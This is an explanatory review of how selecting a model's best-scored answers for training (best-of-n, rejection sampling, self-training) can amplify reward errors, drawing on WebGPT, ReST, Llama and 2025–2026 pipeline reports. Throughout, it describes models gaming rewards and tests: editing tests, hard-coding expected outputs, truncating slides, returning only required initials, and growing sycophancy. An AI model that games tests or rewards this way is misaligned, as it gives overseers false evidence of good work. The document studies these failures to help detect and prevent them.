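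The researchers collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of these, or fewer than 200, were cheats. The researchers fine-tuned several smaller models on this set and then trained them with GRPO on the same proxy reward. The filter worked as it does in self-training, although the solutions came from a stronger model.

Immediately after fine-tuning, the models almost never cheated. During reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B learned to cheat on 80% to 90% of puzzles, and in the final evaluation the rate exceeded 96%. Neither learned to cheat during reinforcement learning without the fine-tuning. Some smaller models cheated less than 20% of the time, and Llama-3.1-8B hardly ever did.

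When the researchers removed the cheats from the fine-tuning data for Qwen2.5-7B and repeated the same reinforcement learning, cheating stayed near zero. The cheating therefore depended on fewer than 200 examples. A developer who tested the model trained on them before reinforcement learning would have found almost nothing wrong. A rare exploit in a large training set may have little visible effect after one round, as the earlier argument suggested, but it can still prepare a model to exploit the reward later.

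The cheating also spread to HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. Here the models couldn't edit the tests, but they could see up to three of them and write code that just returned the expected outputs. A language model flagged such solutions, in moderate to substantial agreement with human reviewers. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share it flagged rose from 4% in the original Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to 41% after both stages of training, and from 3% to 38% in Qwen2.5-7B. The models had trained on a different trick, so they seem to have learned a general tendency to satisfy the tests by any means.

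A user who received o4-mini's filtered solutions directly would have seen a cheat about once in 80 puzzles, and o4-mini's answers to other problems would have stayed the same. However, most of the increase in the smaller models came during reinforcement learning. The experiment doesn't show whether several rounds of filtered fine-tuning would have produced that increase.

Unwanted behaviour can spread even when every selected answer is good. Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so the only way to pass every test was to write a special case for it. A system prompt encouraged the model to do this, and it did so 28% of the time. The researchers drew ten answers per problem and kept 146 honest ones in total, checking the selection partly by hand. They then fine-tuned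 the model on these answers without the system prompt that had encouraged cheating.

The fine-tuned model cheated more often than the original model on new problems of the same kind. When the researchers kept the system prompt in the training data, the cheating rate fell. The increase probably came from the reasoning that the model wrote before its code. In half of the selected answers, the model mentioned the tests in its reasoning, and in about a third it stated an intention to pass them. Fine-tuning reinforced this reasoning along with the honest code, whereas someone using the same best-of-10 selection at inference would just have received the honest code.

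The effect also appeared in GPT-4o when it was trained on the same answers. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already cheated often, cheated less after the training, but still more than when the training data included the system prompt. Azarbal and colleagues confirmed the result only in this programming task and a multiple-choice version of it, and they think this mechanism almost certainly doesn't explain why leading models cheat. They also didn't try fine-tuning on the code alone, which would show directly whether the reasoning was responsible.

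## What human ratings and published training pipelines show

In most of the experiments so far, another model judged the answers, and it may have shared the reward model's errors. Two early papers used human ratings instead, one to compare best-of-n with reinforcement learning and the other to test self-training. Published accounts of how developers trained their models add weaker evidence, because they only show which problems developers met and what they did about them.

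### People compare best-of-n with reinforcement learning

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3 to search the web and answer questions with references. They fine-tuned the model on about 6,000 human demonstrations, then trained a reward model on about 16,000 human comparisons of answers. They kept another 5,500 comparisons for evaluation but give no separate count for the test described here.

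Raters preferred the best of 64 answers, as scored by a reward model, to a single answer from the fine-tuned model 68% of the time. They preferred answers from a model trained with PPO against the same reward model 58% of the time. On the Bradley-Terry scale, best-of-n gained about 0.75 points, more than twice PPO's gain of about 0.32. Combining the two methods was hardly better than best-of-n alone.

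Reinforcement learning had also moved the model further, to a KL divergence of about 12 nats, whereas best-of-64 reaches at most 3.2. The researchers had compared a couple of stopping points using human ratings, so training for too long probably doesn't explain the result.

Nakano and colleagues suggest other explanations. Most of the comparisons used to train the reward model came from the fine-tuned model and from best-of-n, so its scores may have been more reliable for best-of-n than for the answers that PPO produced. Best-of-64 also gave the model 64 attempts at each question and let it visit many more websites before the reward model picked an answer. This second advantage has nothing to do with reward model errors, so the ten-point difference doesn't measure how much each method amplifies them.

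In the same paper, the researchers trained a second reward model on separate data to use as a judge, and found that it predicted human preferences well for best-of-n up to n = 64. They limited this finding to systems that had not gone through reinforcement learning, and expected the second model's scores to become too high at larger n as well. These limits add to the doubts about the result of Mukobi and colleagues, who used such a judge to compare self-training with best-of-16.

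### People judge self-training

The most direct evidence from human ratings on self-training comes from machine translation. In *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023) had a model write many translations of each sentence and fine-tuned it on those that scored above a threshold. They then raised the threshold and fine-tuned again on the same batch, up to five times, before sampling new translations from the improved model.

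On a German-to-English dataset, the average reward rose from 70.9 out of 100 to 77.8 after one round of sampling and 83.1 after two. Human raters scored translations from 0 to 6, and every version of ReST they judged did better than the original model. But they ranked the versions differently from the reward model, favouring a single round of sampling even though the reward kept rising with more. By human judgement, over-optimisation began with the second round. The paper doesn't state the number of ratings, so it is hard to tell how precisely they locate the peak.

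The errors of ReST's reward model were largest on bad translations. Its scores varied much more among translations that people rated 3 or lower, probably because its training data consisted mostly of good ones. This means a high threshold can favour bad translations. In an invented example, good translations score 0.85 on average with a standard deviation of 0.05, and bad ones score 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.20. At a threshold of 0.90, about 16% of each group passes. At 0.95, about 2% of the good ones and 11% of the bad ones pass. ReST raised its threshold in steps, to as high as 0.99.

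Gulcehre and colleagues had also looked for exploits in advance by giving the reward model hand-made test cases, such as translations with sentences shuffled or repeated. Repeating a sentence sometimes raised the score. Such tests take little effort and can find exploits that ordinary answers would rarely contain, but they find only the exploits that somebody thinks to test for.

Adding best-of-n to self-training raised the reward further. With 200 samples, a model trained through three thresholds reached the maximum reward, above that of the human reference translations. The researchers report only the reward for this combination. People had already preferred a different version from the one the reward model scored highest, so the maximum reward is poor evidence that these translations were better than the human ones.

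Scores and human judgment diverged even before reward models were trained on preferences. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) reports that reinforcement learning improved BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, but barely changed human ratings. The human evaluation used only 500 examples and the gain in BLEU was small, so the raters may have missed a real improvement.

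### Fresh comparisons and samples from earlier rounds

ReST kept one reward model throughout, whereas Meta kept updating its reward models while training the chat models in *Llama 2* (2023). Annotators compared answers from the current models every week and eventually supplied more than 1.4 million comparisons. Meta used them to train new reward models and five successive versions of the chat model. After ordinary fine-tuning, the first four versions used only self-training on the top answer to each prompt. Meta later added PPO after this step.

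New human comparisons address systematic errors and exploits that appear as the model's answers change, and the controlled experiments by Wolf and colleagues support using them. These comparisons can't correct errors that the annotators share, such as a preference for confident answers they don't have time to check.

Meta's reward model for helpfulness agreed with annotators on 63% of Meta's own test comparisons. Agreement was 81% when annotators called one answer significantly better and 55% when they called the difference negligible or were unsure. Many of the errors were therefore on pairs where the choice mattered little.

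Meta also checked for over-optimisation with a more general reward model, trained on public data, and saw no divergence. In comparisons with ChatGPT, Meta's own reward models gave its chat model a higher win rate than GPT-4 did, although GPT-4 also preferred the latest version more than 60% of the time. Scores from the reward model used in training were therefore somewhat inflated.

Up to the third version, Meta trained each model only on answers selected from the previous version's output. The third version was better overall but worse at some things, such as writing rhyming lines. Meta then added the best answers from all earlier rounds to the training set. It reports, without giving figures, that this solved the problem and considerably improved performance.

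Meta treated the loss as forgetting, which can happen even if every selected answer is good. But adding older samples should also slow the growth of exploits. In the earlier example with repeated best-of-8, exploits made up 0.8%, 6% and 40% of the first three training sets. Pooling the three sets equally before the third round of fine-tuning would reduce the share from 40% to about 16%. This protects less than mixing in unselected answers, because reward models also chose the older samples and may have shared a bias.

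*CacheRL* (2026) reports a similar regression in a model trained to call external tools, such as a search function, over several turns. GPT-5 graded 1,527 example runs, and the developers kept the 673 that scored at least 3 out of 5. Training on these alone reduced the rate at which the model called tools from 83% to 52%, even though each run had received a good grade. The selected runs averaged only 1.5 tool calls, compared with 8.1 in the original training data, because they came from a pool that the developers had already limited to short runs. Adding the original 3,689 examples restored the tool calls and kept the improvement in answer quality.

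In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta sampled 10 to 30 answers per prompt and again kept the one its reward model scored highest. The answers usually came from the best model of the previous round, but sometimes from the model best at a particular skill, which should help preserve skills that a later round has weakened. The selection in each round is moderate, but it accumulates across rounds. If the reward model never changed and each new model imitated the selected answers perfectly, two rounds of best-of-30 would be equivalent to best-of-900.

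### Verifiers and hand-written filters

For mathematics, code and other tasks with checkable answers, developers often avoid learned reward models. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), DeepSeek said it used rules to check accuracy and format during large-scale reinforcement learning of its reasoning model R1 because it had found that learned reward models could be exploited. It also abandoned reward models that score each step, partly for the same reason. A later stage fine-tuned the model on about 600,000 selected reasoning samples and 200,000 samples for writing and other general tasks.

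The *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes how ByteDance combined verifiers with repeated self-training for a model that reads images and video. In each round, ByteDance improved a fine-tuned model by reinforcement learning, then had it answer new, difficult prompts. ByteDance used verifiers to select the correct answers and added them to the fine-tuning data for the next round. It had completed four rounds by the time of the report and described the improvements as consistent.

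The verifiers judged only whether an answer was correct, so ByteDance wrote text-matching rules to remove answers with endless repetition, overthinking and other unwanted patterns. The rules catch systematic errors that the verifiers can't detect, but only those the developers have already noticed.

ByteDance also reduced false positives in its reinforcement learning on science and mathematics problems by removing the options from multiple-choice questions, which makes a lucky guess much less likely. Suppose a model can solve a four-option question 10% of the time and otherwise picks an option at random. It will be marked correct 32.5% of the time, and fewer than a third of those passes will come from real solutions.

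ByteDance used more cautious methods where it had no verifier. It filtered some general training data first with a language model that compared each answer with a reference, and then with a reward model. People also checked some of the generated answers for mistakes. During reinforcement learning, ByteDance applied a small KL penalty to prompts scored by the reward model, to limit exploitation of that model, but none to prompts scored by verifiers.

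A verifier can be exact and still measure the wrong thing. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes using GRPO to reward a language model for company use when its answers met requirements a program could check. The reward rose while the answers became much shorter and less useful. When one prompt asked a question and required certain initials, the model returned only the initials, and the verifier correctly confirmed that they were there. To prevent this exploit, the reward would also have to depend on whether the model answered the question.

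### Newer pipelines

Pipelines from 2026 still use selected samples, often between two stages of reinforcement learning. For *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a model for robots and other physical systems, the developers sampled four answers per question from a model already trained by reinforcement learning. They filtered the answers with a verifier and a language-model critic, and favoured questions on which the remaining answers agreed. They then trained a fresh copy of the pre-trained model on about a million of the selected answers.

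The agreement test should remove many lucky guesses, because they seldom repeat. It doesn't catch a mistake the model makes every time, as Shen and colleagues found with majority voting. If such a mistake passes all three filters and enters the training data, starting from a fresh copy of the model doesn't help either.

*GLM-5* (2026) reports that a model being trained to make presentation slides cut off overlong content and manipulated spacing to satisfy the reward functions. The developers improved these functions and later used them to select examples for fine-tuning, so the filter will miss any exploit that the functions still miss. Human evaluators preferred GLM-5's slides to those from its predecessor, GLM-4.5, at an overall rate of 67.5%, but the two models differ in many ways, so this doesn't show how much the selection helped.

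To combine skills in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek trained specialist models for different domains by reinforcement learning, then had a general model learn from them while writing its own answers. This replaced a stage of reinforcement learning on mixed tasks. Reward errors can still reach the general model, since it may imitate habits the specialists learned from flawed rewards.

### How much the selection contributes

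Lambert calls rejection sampling, his term for fine-tuning on the top answers, "one of the most widely used yet least documented methods" in preference fine-tuning. As the pipelines above show, a developer may change the prompts, the reward model, the amount of data and the training method between versions, so a better model doesn't prove that any one safeguard worked. Developers also have little reason to publish detailed accounts of models they abandoned. DeepSeek's account of its failed attempts is unusual, and even those failures came from early experiments on a model that succeeded.

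Lambert proposes fine-tuning one copy of the model on the answers that the reward model scores highest and, as a control, another copy on randomly chosen answers to the same prompts. If the first copy does no better than the second, the reward model has contributed nothing useful on those prompts.

*The Verification Horizon* (2026) includes a test of this kind for coding agents. A stronger model wrote complete software projects and then graded its own work. All the projects had already passed rule-based filters. A smaller model, Qwen 3.6 Turbo, was fine-tuned on different selections of these projects, so this wasn't self-training. The table gives the smaller model's final score for each selection.

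| Training data | Examples | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.4 |
| Random selection | 9,139 | 21.6 |
| Projects graded 8 or higher | 9,139 | 23.5 |
| All projects that passed the rules | 19,050 | 24.8 |

Training on a random selection added 10.2 points, and selecting the same amount of data by grade added another 1.9. Training on all the data gave the best result, although that run also had more training steps. A developer who compared only the first and third rows would have greatly overestimated the grader's contribution.

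*daVinci-Agency* (2026) reports a much larger effect from filtering. The researchers fine-tuned the language model GLM-4.6 on 1,181 of its own attempts at long tasks. Without a filter, its average score over several benchmarks fell from 0.405 to 0.205. With a filter and the same number of examples, it rose only slightly, to 0.421. In theory, training a model on an unselected sample of its own answers should leave it unchanged, so the unfiltered attempts probably differed from what the model normally writes, or the fine-tuning itself did harm.

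These controls measure ability at a task, but a reward model can also change a model's behaviour in other ways. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) tested this by fine-tuning models with unwanted traits on their own answers, selected by an independent reward model. Exploiting rewards became less common in 13 of 20 runs, a split that could easily arise by chance. Sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) systematically increased. A developer who tracked only benchmark accuracy could miss such a change, even with a random control.
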